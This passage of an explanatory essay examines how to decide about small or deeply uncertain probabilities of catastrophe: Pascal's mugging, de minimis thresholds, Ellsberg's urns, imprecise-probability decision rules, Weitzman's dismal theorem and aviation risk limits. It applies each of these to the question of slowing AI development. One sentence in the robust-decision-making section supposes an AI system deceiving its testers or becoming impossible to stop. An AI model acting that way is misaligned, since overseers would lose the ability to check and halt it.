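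Wilkinson also argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clearly mistakes, and they matter for AI because many estimates of the risk are near 1%. But it could still be right to ignore a risk as small as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

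The best-known way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, as Jones's growth model does for income when γ is 2. Suppose n good lives are worth

n ÷ (n + 1 billion)

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. On this scale, a 0.1% chance of saving 2,000 lives is worth twice as much as saving one life for sure. Now multiply both numbers of lives by a billion. The certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.001, so the certain option is 500 times better. Wilkinson finds it implausible that a change of scale could reverse the ranking when every life matters equally.

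A ceiling also makes decisions depend on events that nobody can affect. Suppose the choice is between saving 100 million lives for sure and a 9% chance of saving 10 billion. The formula gives 0.091 for the sure option and 0.082 for the gamble, so the sure option ranks higher. But if a billion good lives already exist in a distant galaxy, or existed in the past, the sure option adds 0.024 and the gamble adds 0.038, so the gamble ranks higher. Someone deciding what to do today would need to estimate how many good lives there have been, even in ancient Egypt, to know how close the world already is to the ceiling.

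Timid theories don't even avoid all long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the records of its happy past are fake. If the past was as good as it seems, the world's value is near the upper limit these theories set, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could then be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the records are fake.

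Recklessness also has problems. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ...), so the total is infinite. If the prizes are units of value instead of dollars, the game is better than any prize it can give, so a player would swap any winnings for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory must either rank a game like this above every prize it can give or violate an even more basic principle, that one option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good whatever happens.

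If value has no ceiling, the expected value of humanity's future might not exist. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* (2022) that the possible futures include such extreme good and bad outcomes that their probability-weighted sum is undefined. Ordinary expected-value theory then can't rank any two actions, so Wilkinson proposes an extension of the theory to fix this.

Being unsure which theory is right does little to avoid recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who gives a reckless theory any credence, and handles that uncertainty by the usual expected-utility method, has to act recklessly, because the stakes according to that theory outweigh everything else.

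The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a more relaxed conclusion in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He argues that people can put decision theory aside when the values are so huge that it gives absurd results. That seems sensible for the devil's tickets, but it is less helpful for AI, because people disagree about whether the deaths of 8.2 billion people, or the loss of trillions of future lives, are stakes huge enough to justify putting the theory aside.

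### Ignoring what is very unlikely

Many people's first reaction to the mugger is that a probability of one in 10 quadrillion is practically zero. In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Risk analysts call the cutoff below which a probability is ignored a de minimis threshold.

Proposed thresholds for ignoring a probability differ by many orders of magnitude. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) cites proposals of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and a philosopher who thought nobody doubted that 1 in a trillion was negligible. According to Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, the philosopher Bradley Monton infers his threshold from his own choices. He would pay $50 for a turn at the St Petersburg game, assuming that every dollar matters equally. Each possible toss adds $1 to the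 game's expected value, so he must be counting only the first 50 tosses, which puts his threshold between about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion and 1 in 2.3 quadrillion.

Monton argues for a threshold because people live only once. Over millions of similar bets, rare wins would make up for the losses, but nobody lives long enough to make that many, so always maximizing expected value can make someone's life almost certain to go badly. Wilkinson replies that this argument is weaker in ethics because how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, and if enough of them take independent long shots, some will succeed.

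Ignoring probabilities below a threshold leads to strange choices near the cutoff. The rule favors a chance of creating one happy life just above the threshold over a practically identical chance of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives just below it.

A strict threshold can also lead an analyst to rank two options equally when one is plainly worse. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of two playground paints that are alike except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the analyst would rank the paints equally, even if the safer paint costs no more. Using tiny probabilities to break ties fixes this case, but the analyst would still choose the riskier paint if it were a cent cheaper.

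The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that people who ignore chances below some threshold are open to money pumps, series of trades that each look good but together leave a person worse off. Suppose a charity ignores chances below 1 in 1,000. It can either save one life for sure or take a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of saving a million, and it prefers the second option. Then it learns that a coin toss will decide whether either project goes ahead. Before the toss, the chance of saving a million is only 0.75 in 1,000, so the charity ignores it and pays a small fee to switch to saving the one life. If the coin lands heads, the chance is again 1.5 in 1,000, and the charity pays another fee to switch back to the option it started with. If the coin lands tails, neither project goes ahead and the charity has lost the first fee.

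### The same risk in smaller pieces

Whether a risk falls below a threshold can depend on how someone divides it. Suppose AI has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next three years, at a constant rate. The chance of a catastrophe in any one month is then

1 − 0.97^(1/36) ≈ 0.00085

or 0.085%. An official who ignores monthly risks below 1 in 1,000 would ignore this one in all 36 months, even though the three-year risk is 30 times the threshold. A much lower threshold only requires smaller pieces. At one in a million, the official could ignore the same risk every half-hour. Rethink Priorities makes the same point about a car journey with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident. The chance of an accident in any single inch of the drive is tiny, so a driver who considered each inch separately would never wear a seat belt.

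Lundgren and Stefánsson show that people can also split a risk across groups of people. Suppose a chemical has a one in a million chance of killing each person exposed to it, and officials ignore such a risk if it affects no more than 1,000 people. In a town of 1,000, the chance that anyone dies is about 0.1%, so the town approves the chemical. If 10,000 such towns approve it for the same reason, the expected number of deaths is about 10, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%.

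Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody can apply the threshold to the whole risk, across everyone affected and all future years, which would be the obvious solution. A regulator would have to know which other chemicals people will introduce later and how their risks will add up, but a threshold was meant to spare people such calculations. They conclude that thresholds have no place in rational decision making.

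This shows that no threshold can be a basic principle of rational choice, but a rough one might still be useful in practice. Terje Aven and Seif defend thresholds on practical grounds, and *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to them. The philosopher Martin Smith proposes ignoring possibilities that are abnormal, rather than those with a low probability. Dividing a risk into months need not make it more abnormal, so Smith's rule may avoid the problem above. But because the rule does not depend on probability, it might also let people ignore something quite likely. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) raises three objections to Smith's theory, which he answers in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

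The division problem has a simple practical answer, at least for the 3% AI risk. Someone deciding on a three-year policy should look at the risk over three years, because that is the period the decision affects.

### When evidence can't tell small numbers apart

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises donors, defends a more limited kind of rounding down. It distinguishes known chances, like those in a coin-tossing game, from low probabilities we assign because we don't know how the world works. Our evidence about the mugger can't show whether the chance of payment is one in a billion or one in a trillion, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide. Yet the decision may depend on which it is. Rethink Priorities argues that it is reasonable to treat the probability as zero in such cases.

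Monton gives an example of how delicate these comparisons are. If you pay a mugger who promises a billion dollars, you'll have nothing left for a second mugger who might promise two billion. If your credence in the first promise is one in a billion, you should keep your wallet when the chance of meeting an honest second mugger is above one in two billion, and hardly anyone can judge whether it is.

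This version is less open to the charge that thresholds are arbitrary, because the quality of the evidence sets the cutoff. But poor evidence doesn't by itself justify choosing zero. A ruler marked in centimetres can't measure the thickness of a coin, but that doesn't mean the coin has no thickness. If the evidence is consistent with any probability from zero to one in a million, anyone who uses zero has to explain why it is a better choice than the middle of the range.

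Rethink Priorities accepts that the answer depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and the chance that one more missile would stop it is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Wasting a missile is far less serious than losing the Earth, so rounding the chance down to zero seems reckless. The case for rounding down is better if the missile could also do harm, for example if terrorists might steal it and steer another asteroid towards us. With several tiny probabilities on each side and no way to compare them, an expected-value calculation gives little guidance.

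### Does AI risk belong here?

Most published estimates of the danger AI poses to everyone are too high to make it a case of Pascal's mugging. A risk between 0.1% and 10% is at least ten times the highest threshold Lundgren and Stefánsson mention for ignoring a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe within twelve months, which is at that threshold, but their figure for the end of 2030 was 47 times higher.

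The chance that one person's work or donation prevents a catastrophe is different from the chance of the catastrophe itself. People confused the two in an argument that began when the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and time. Matthews reported hearing there that work on AI risk is worthwhile however small its chance of success. He objected that nobody could tell whether a donation's chance of saving humanity was 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰.

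*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* accused Matthews of mistaking deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. He had given reasons to be unsure whether advanced AI was possible or dangerous, but none of them implied that useful safety research had less than a 1 in 100 chance of success. The response also quoted Rob Wiblin, who compared safety work with political campaigning. He estimated that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the result, and had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning because the chance was too small.

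A commenter defended Matthews, saying that his example was a $1,000 donation and that evidence about AI in general said little about how much such a sum could do. This is a fair point, because someone who doesn't know whether AI is dangerous might start with a probability near 50% that it is, but has no reason to start anywhere near 50% that $1,000 will save the world.

One way to estimate such a chance is to start with what many people could achieve together. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and everyone who contributes gets equal credit. The second row of the table shows each researcher's share if 10,000 researchers do the work, and the third shows each donation's share if there are ten million donations.

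| Contribution | Chance of preventing extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| The whole programme | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million |
| One of 10,000 researchers | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
| One donation of $1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.82 |

The researcher's chance matches the bottom of Wiblin's range for a campaigner. The donor's chance is a thousand times smaller, which puts it below a one-in-a-million threshold but above Monton's. The donation is still worth comparing with other uses of the money. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that $3,710 given to a malaria charity prevents the death of one young child, so $1,000 would save about 0.27 lives. On these assumptions, the AI donation does about three times as much good. But if the programme cut the risk by only 0.0015 percentage points, the AI donation would save about 0.012 lives, and the malaria donation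 would do more than 20 times as much good.

Neither result depends on astronomical stakes. If only people now alive count, no one can save more than 8.2 billion lives, so a mugger can't strengthen his case by naming a larger number. The donor's real problem is that nobody knows how much the programme would reduce the risk.

The donor also can't dismiss a contribution just because it is small. The philosopher Richard Chappell imagines a killer asteroid and a billion people who could each do something to make extinction slightly less likely. If each of them fires a missile with an independent one in a billion chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

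1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 63%

If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires and everyone dies. Kosonen suggests that people in this position should judge all their choices together, and that none of them should ignore their own chance if the combined probability is above the threshold.

Pascal's mugging fails this test. Either the mugger has magic powers or he does not, so the chance that anybody receives the happy days stays tiny even if a vast number of people pay. AI safety work falls in between. Its projects could all fail for a shared reason, for example if no known method can control superintelligence. But if there is only a 10% chance that any of the research is useful, and useful research would cut the risk by one percentage point, the researchers together still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction.

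Even if many contributions add up, some may not be worth their cost. The first $1 billion may fund the best projects and the tenth billion much weaker ones, so a donor should ask what the next $1,000 would do, given what others are already giving. If most of the benefit came from the first billion, a later donation would do less than the average in the table.

Counting future lives brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing that everyday acts have a minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. If ten trillion future lives are at stake and buying the pint has a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, it saves ten lives in expectation. But nobody has evidence for that probability, and refusing might be just as likely to prevent extinction. A research programme with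 a plausible way of reducing the risk is a better use of the money, even if its chance of success is also small.

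## How should we choose when no one knows the probability?

A government considering whether to slow AI down may be unable to say whether the risk of catastrophe is closer to one in 10,000 or one in ten, but expected-value reasoning requires a single probability. Some theorists think people facing deep uncertainty can reasonably decline to give one. Anyone who declines needs another rule for choosing, and the available rules can lead to different choices in the same situation.

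### Betting on an unknown urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two tests. The first uses two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One urn has 50 of each colour, but you don't know how many of each are in the other. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn. But they would rather bet on red from the known urn than from the unknown one, and they feel the same way about black. No probability fits both preferences. The first suggests that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the second suggests the same about black, yet the two chances must add up to 100%.

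The second test uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Wins $100 on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red (I) to a bet on black (II), but prefer a bet on black or yellow (IV) to a bet on red or yellow (III). If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added to both as a winning colour. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard defence of acting on probabilities, held that adding the same prize to both options should never reverse a preference.

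Ellsberg found that many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after he explained the conflict. He had asked them informally, not in a controlled experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many later experiments showed the same pattern, though some suggest it is less common than people think.

Ellsberg's explanation is that people care about the quality of their information as well as its content. He called poor or conflicting information "ambiguity". Al-Najjar and Weinstein, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offer one alternative. They think people treat the unknown urn like a stranger's bet, suspecting that whoever offers it has an advantage. If so, people are applying a sensible habit in a situation where it doesn't fit.

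A player who may choose between the two colours can also remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Tossing a coin to decide whether to slow AI down or carry on would not remove the ambiguity, because both options turn out worse if the danger is high.

### A range in place of a number

Theorists who take Ellsberg's choices seriously often represent a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise probability that the evidence doesn't rule out. Someone unsure about AI might have a committee whose members put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from 0.01% to 10%.

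Narrow probability ranges seldom cause trouble. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024) mentions a hazard with a probability between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000, and a regulator could use either end without changing many decisions. In the AI example, the highest probability is a thousand times the lowest.

Bayesians usually reply that people have to act, and that any action implies some probability. If slowing down makes sense only above a certain risk, an official who slows down acts as if the risk is above it. Ellsberg imagines a defender of Savage objecting similarly that a best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg's cautious decision maker answers that the estimate rests on very little evidence: "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies". When the stakes are high, this person also wants to know how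 bad the expected result could reasonably be.

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that using ranges of probabilities can lead people to turn down a guaranteed gain. Take any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A pays you $15 if the claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true. Bet B pays you $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. You know in advance that you will be offered B immediately after A. Taking both guarantees you $5, so rejecting both is a mistake.

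People with a single probability never make this mistake, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. But suppose someone's range is 10% to 80%, and they judge each bet by the least favourable probability. At 80% they expect to lose $5 on A, and at 10% they expect to lose $7.50 on B, so they reject both. They could use the middle of the range, 45%, but Elga thinks this would defeat the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too poor to justify a single probability, it would be odd if it justified a value of exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

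*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The cautious person above could do so by judging their total position at each step. Having taken A, they would add B, because the two together guarantee $5. If they foresee this, they take A. Elga's argument is therefore strong against judging each bet in isolation, but weaker against ranges as such. People still disagree about it, and a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses it to dismiss the worry that altruists have no reason to prefer any action to any other.

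### One decision under several rules

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100,000 units, and slowing down would cost 100 and halve the risk. If the risk without a slowdown is p, the expected costs are

Proceed: 100,000p

Slow down: 100 + 50,000p

These are equal at p = 0.2%, so expected-value reasoning favours slowing down above 0.2% and proceeding below it. If we know only that p lies between 0.01% and 10%, the choice depends on which decision rule we use.

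| Rule | Proceed | Slow down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at 0.01% | 10 | 105 | Proceed |
| Expected cost at 10% | 10,000 | 5,100 | Slow down |
| Worst outcome | 100,000 | 100,100 | Proceed |
| Expected cost at the worst probability | 10,000 | 5,100 | Slow down |
| Greatest possible regret | 4,900 | 95 | Slow down |
| Ellsberg's mixed rule (best estimate 0.1%, given three quarters of the weight) | 2,575 | 1,388 | Slow down |
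| Agreement across the range | 10 to 10,000 | 105 to 5,100 | No verdict |

The maximin rule chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, ignoring probabilities. Catastrophe remains possible whether or not we slow down, so slowing down only adds its cost of 100 to the worst case. By this rule, a measure that cut the risk from 10% to one in a billion would be worth nothing, but one that cut it to exactly zero would be worth almost 100,000. An article on AI regulation in Lawfare recommends a maximin strategy when a new technology creates a nontrivial and unquantifiable risk of catastrophe. Taken literally, maximin supports precautions against AI only if they make catastrophe impossible, and hardly any proposed precaution does.

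People who appeal to maximin may really have in mind the rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put forward in 1989 in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. It gives each action the score

lowest value of E(u) for any probability in the set

where E(u) is the action's expected utility, and it recommends the action with the highest score. In the example, this means comparing expected costs at 10%. The rule explains Ellsberg's choices, because a person who bets on black considers the case where there are no black balls, and a person who bets on yellow considers the case where there are no yellow ones. Its weakness is that the top of the range decides everything. The verdict would be the same if the range ran from 9.9% to 10%, and adding a single forecaster who says 50% would make the rule willing to pay five times as much for a slowdown.

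The minimax regret rule is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret. An action's regret is how much its expected cost exceeds that of the best action for the true probability. Slowing down has a regret of 95 if the risk is really 0.01%, and proceeding has a regret of 4,900 if it is really 10%. Slowing down has the smaller maximum regret, so it is the choice under this rule.

These two rules can disagree when precautions cost more. If slowing down cost 4,000, the worst-probability rule would still favour it, because its expected loss would be 9,000, compared with 10,000 for proceeding. Minimax regret would favour proceeding, because slowing down could be worse than proceeding by as much as 3,995, while proceeding could be worse by at most 1,000. With just these two options, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value at the midpoint of the range, about 5%, and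 the worst-probability rule matches expected value at 10%. A Bayesian could fairly ask why anyone should act as if the risk were 10% without believing it.

Ellsberg wanted a compromise, since he thought that looking only at the worst case ignores whatever evidence people do have. His rule gives each action the score

ρ × (expected value at the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst expected value in the range)

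where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the person's confidence in the best estimate. If the best estimate is a risk of 0.1%, plain expected-value reasoning favours proceeding. Ellsberg's rule favours slowing down unless ρ is above about 99%, because proceeding at the best estimate saves only 50 and slowing down in the worst case saves 4,900.

The last rule in the table prefers one action to another only if it does better at every probability in the set. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a natural way to extend expected value to ranges. Here the rule allows either choice. It would recommend slowing down only if the cost were below 5, and proceeding only if the cost were above 5,000. Allowing either choice doesn't mean the options are equally good. If they were, any reduction in the cost of slowing down would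 make it the better option, but the rule still allows either choice when the cost falls from 100 to 90.

Strong new evidence could produce agreement. It would need to multiply everyone's odds of catastrophe by just over 20 for all of them to favour slowing down, or divide those odds by about 55.5 for all of them to favour proceeding.

Rules based on agreement can also give different results when there is a third option. Suppose a half-measure costs 60 and removes a quarter of the risk. Proceeding beats it whenever the risk is below 0.24%, and slowing down beats it whenever the risk is above 0.16%, so the half-measure is never the best option. The rule in the table still permits it, because neither alternative beats it across the whole range. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, allows only options that are best at some probability in the set, so it excludes the half-measure. *Decision Making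 under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares both rules with several others.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines agreement with caution. It calls a choice objectively rational if every probability in the set supports it, and subjectively rational if it is best under the worst-probability rule. In the example, slowing down is only subjectively rational, so its supporters can defend it but can't show that everyone must accept it.

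### The dismal theorem

So far we have assumed that the size of the loss is known. It may also be uncertain, and the economist Martin Weitzman argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this uncertainty can dominate the calculation.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 1,000, a 1% chance of losing 10,000, a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 100 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the possibilities would add 100, 10, 1 and so on, for a total of about 111. Distributions in which extreme outcomes stay relatively likely have "fat tails".

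Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives a reason to expect fat tails when people learn about a catastrophe from limited evidence. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation. The chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations below the average is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If people have to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the chance rises to about 1 in 3,700, because the true spread may be wider than the sample suggests. More observations help, but no finite number makes the far tail thin.

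Each further loss hurts more as people get closer to having nothing. In Weitzman's model, this harm grows faster than the probability of such losses shrinks. The expected value of having a little more to consume in the future is then infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost anything today to get it.

Setting a minimum level of consumption can remove the infinity. In one version of Weitzman's model, this minimum is about 1% of today's level if civilization is valued at 100 times a year's consumption per person, and 0.1% if it is valued at 1,000 times. But the recommended policy then depends heavily on the minimum, and nobody knows what it should be.

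William Nordhaus, who pioneered economic models of climate change, thinks the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he uses a simpler model with two numbers. A lower k means a fatter tail, and a higher α (alpha) means greater aversion to risk. The expected value of extra consumption is finite if

k + 1 > α

With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the two sides are equal and the value is barely infinite, while any thinner tail makes it finite. So a fat tail alone doesn't guarantee an infinite value. Nordhaus measured falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, including during wars and revolutions, and found values of k mostly between 2.3 and 4.5. With k = 3, α would have to be at least 4 for the value to be infinite, which is higher than economists usually observe.

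Nordhaus also finds it unrealistic to assume that losing everything is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if its probability of hitting the Earth were 10 to the power of minus one million. The theorem by itself also has no implications for policy. If no policy can prevent the worst asteroids, their infinite expected harm is the same whatever people do, so it is no reason to choose one policy over another.

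Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He cared less about the mathematics than about the idea that economists treat extreme outcomes too casually in their standard models. For example, they had estimated the damage from small amounts of warming and extended the same curve to much higher temperatures, mostly because the curve was familiar and convenient. Nordhaus later concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

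Both economists mention AI in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among catastrophes that might be comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement". Nordhaus's evidence about output doesn't carry over to AI, because it comes from countries that recovered from wars, whereas humanity might never recover from an AI catastrophe. He also uses ice cores to put an upper limit on how much the planet could warm, but there is no comparable record for AI.

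His point about policy does apply here. A further 1% risk from AI that no slowdown could prevent would add 1,000 to the expected loss of both options in the worked example, so the difference between them would stay the same. If we count only people alive now, the loss has an upper limit, so the expected loss is finite. The theorem could still apply to someone who puts no limit on the value of future generations. But if both options then have an infinite expected loss, the theorem can't show that slowing down is better.

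### Plans that hold up under many assumptions

Engineers and planners often look for an option that does acceptably well in many situations, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The law professor Daniel Farber describes RAND's version of this approach, robust decision making, in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022). Analysts run computer models of a plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They search the results for the conditions in which the plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and run the models again.

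Suppose that in the worked example a government considers any expected cost up to 3,000 acceptable. Proceeding fails if the risk is above 3%, and slowing down fails if it is above 5.8%. Knowing this, analysts might design a third plan in which the government proceeds while testing for danger and stops completely, at a cost of 2,000, if the tests show a risk above 2%. If the tests are free and reliable and stopping removes the danger, the expected cost never exceeds 2,000.

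That plan could fail if an AI system deceived its testers or became impossible to stop before they found anything wrong. The analysts would have to include those cases among their assumptions. Unlike climate planners, they would lack models based on tested science, and a plan that works in thousands of runs of a bad model may still fail in reality. The method is probably more useful for finding ways a policy could go wrong than for showing that it is safe.

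Farber wants regulators to have something simpler as well. Farber criticizes the guidance that the White House gave federal agencies in 2003, which told them to present scenarios when they could not estimate probabilities but said little about how to build the scenarios or what to do with them. His alternative asks officials three questions:

1. What is the best case plausible enough to consider?
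2. What is the worst case plausible enough to consider?
3. How much weight should each get?

Farber calls this the α-precautionary principle, where α is the weight on the worst case (not the same α as Nordhaus's). In the worked example, slowing down is the better choice whenever α is above about 2%, so almost anyone except an extreme optimist would choose it. But that example leaves out the benefits of AI. Suppose that in the best case proceeding would bring a net gain of 30,000, and slowing down would bring only 20,000 because the benefits arrive later. With the same worst cases, slowing down is the better choice only if α is above about 67%.

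The Regulatory Review's *The “α-Precautionary Principle”* (2012) reports that Farber considers both ordinary risk assessment and the usual precautionary principle inadequate for extreme outcomes. His proposal has the advantage that politicians and the public can understand the three questions and argue about the answers. But deciding which cases are "plausible enough" is a rough judgement about probability, and in this example the plausible best case matters as much as the degree of pessimism. Farber accepts that no method suits every situation. His wording for new guidance, reproduced in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), builds on rules that agencies already use for uncertain effects in environmental impact statements.

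### When caution is dangerous too

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. Weitzman considers his theorem a strong form of this principle, but asks whether it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally".

Farber describes several versions of the precautionary principle that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of its leading critics, has proposed for catastrophes. The mildest only requires regulators to take unlikely catastrophes into account. A stronger one adds a margin of safety, like insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its price. Under the strongest, regulators identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

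The main objection is that inaction and delay can also bring catastrophe. A government that slows AI down might lose a chance to prevent an engineered pandemic, or might let a less careful rival take the lead. A principle that forbids any action that could cause a catastrophe would then forbid both slowing down and proceeding.

This defeats the strongest version of the principle, but its effect on the other versions depends on the size of the second danger. Toby Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics implies that a year without a protective superintelligence adds about 0.03 percentage points of risk. If such a pandemic would also cost 100,000, the added risk raises the expected cost of a one-year slowdown by 30. Judged by the worst probability, slowing down still has a much lower expected cost than proceeding, at 5,130 compared with 10,000. The rule would favour proceeding only if the added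 risk exceeded 4.9 percentage points.

The danger that a slowdown makes AI itself riskier is a more serious problem. Suppose nobody knows whether slowing down would halve the risk or, by helping careless developers, raise it by half. At a starting risk of 10%, the worst expected cost of slowing down is now

100 + 0.15 × 100,000 = 15,100

compared with 10,000 for proceeding. The worst-probability rule therefore favours proceeding. So does minimax regret, though only just, because the greatest regret is 5,100 for slowing down and 4,900 for proceeding. Expected value at a 10% risk would still favour slowing down as long as the chance of backfiring was below 49%.

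Rules that focus on the worst case can turn against a precaution if there is even one scenario in which it ends badly, although such rules are usually thought to support caution. People on either side of the debate over AI regulation can almost always think of a bad scenario for the option they oppose. To keep the choice from depending on who can imagine the worse outcome, they have to ask how plausible each scenario is, which brings back the probabilities these rules were meant to avoid.

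A better argument for precaution is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A government can end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can reverse extinction. This supports waiting for better evidence if the pause is temporary and people use it to learn. But delay can also do permanent harm, since people can die waiting for a cure and a careful developer may never regain a lost lead.

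### Policies that help whatever the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are useful whether the risk is high or low, so governments can adopt them without settling the argument about probabilities. Defences against pandemics, for example, save lives even if AI never threatens anyone. In the worked example, such a policy costs less than 5 once its other benefits are subtracted, so every member of the committee can support it.

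Some choices can't be made neutral in this way. If a company wants to publish the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make it work), a government must either allow or prevent it. Once others have copied the weights, no one can take them back. Allowing publication is a good decision if the danger is small and a terrible one if it is large. Delaying the decision prevents publication in the meantime. Requiring tests first is a compromise, but somebody still has to decide what result would be bad enough to stop the release.

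When the evidence supports no verdict, people often fall back on the status quo. Ellsberg noticed that his own rule tends to favour familiar actions over new ones, because people feel more confident about what to expect from the familiar ones. He warned that this confidence may come from ignoring "treacherous possibilities". With AI, it isn't clear which option is the familiar one. Companies are already building more powerful systems, so a government that restricts them is changing course. But the systems themselves would be new, and people have only experienced a world without them. Narayanan and Kapoor's burden-of-proof rule treats unrestricted development as the default, so in practice it means proceeding whenever the probability is in dispute, and the opposite rule would mean slowing down.

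## How do regulators and AI companies limit small chances of catastrophe?

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation use numerical limits to help them decide how much danger to allow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core at or below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. The Federal Aviation Administration wants any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a chance of about 1 in a billion or less per hour of flight. AI companies have mostly set limits on what their models can do, not on the probability of a disaster.

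### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation's probability limits get stricter as the consequences get worse. The table gives the highest average probabilities allowed in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for aircraft makers.

| Severity of the failure | Effect on people | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
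| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one in a billion goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 kinds of system failure that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

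1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit was therefore a rough division of an accident rate that people already lived with.

Nobody could check such a limit by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate the probability from the aircraft's parts instead. Suppose a backup system has an undetected fault one thousandth of the time, and the main system fails once in a million flight hours. The chance that the main system fails while the backup is already broken is

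0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000000001 per hour

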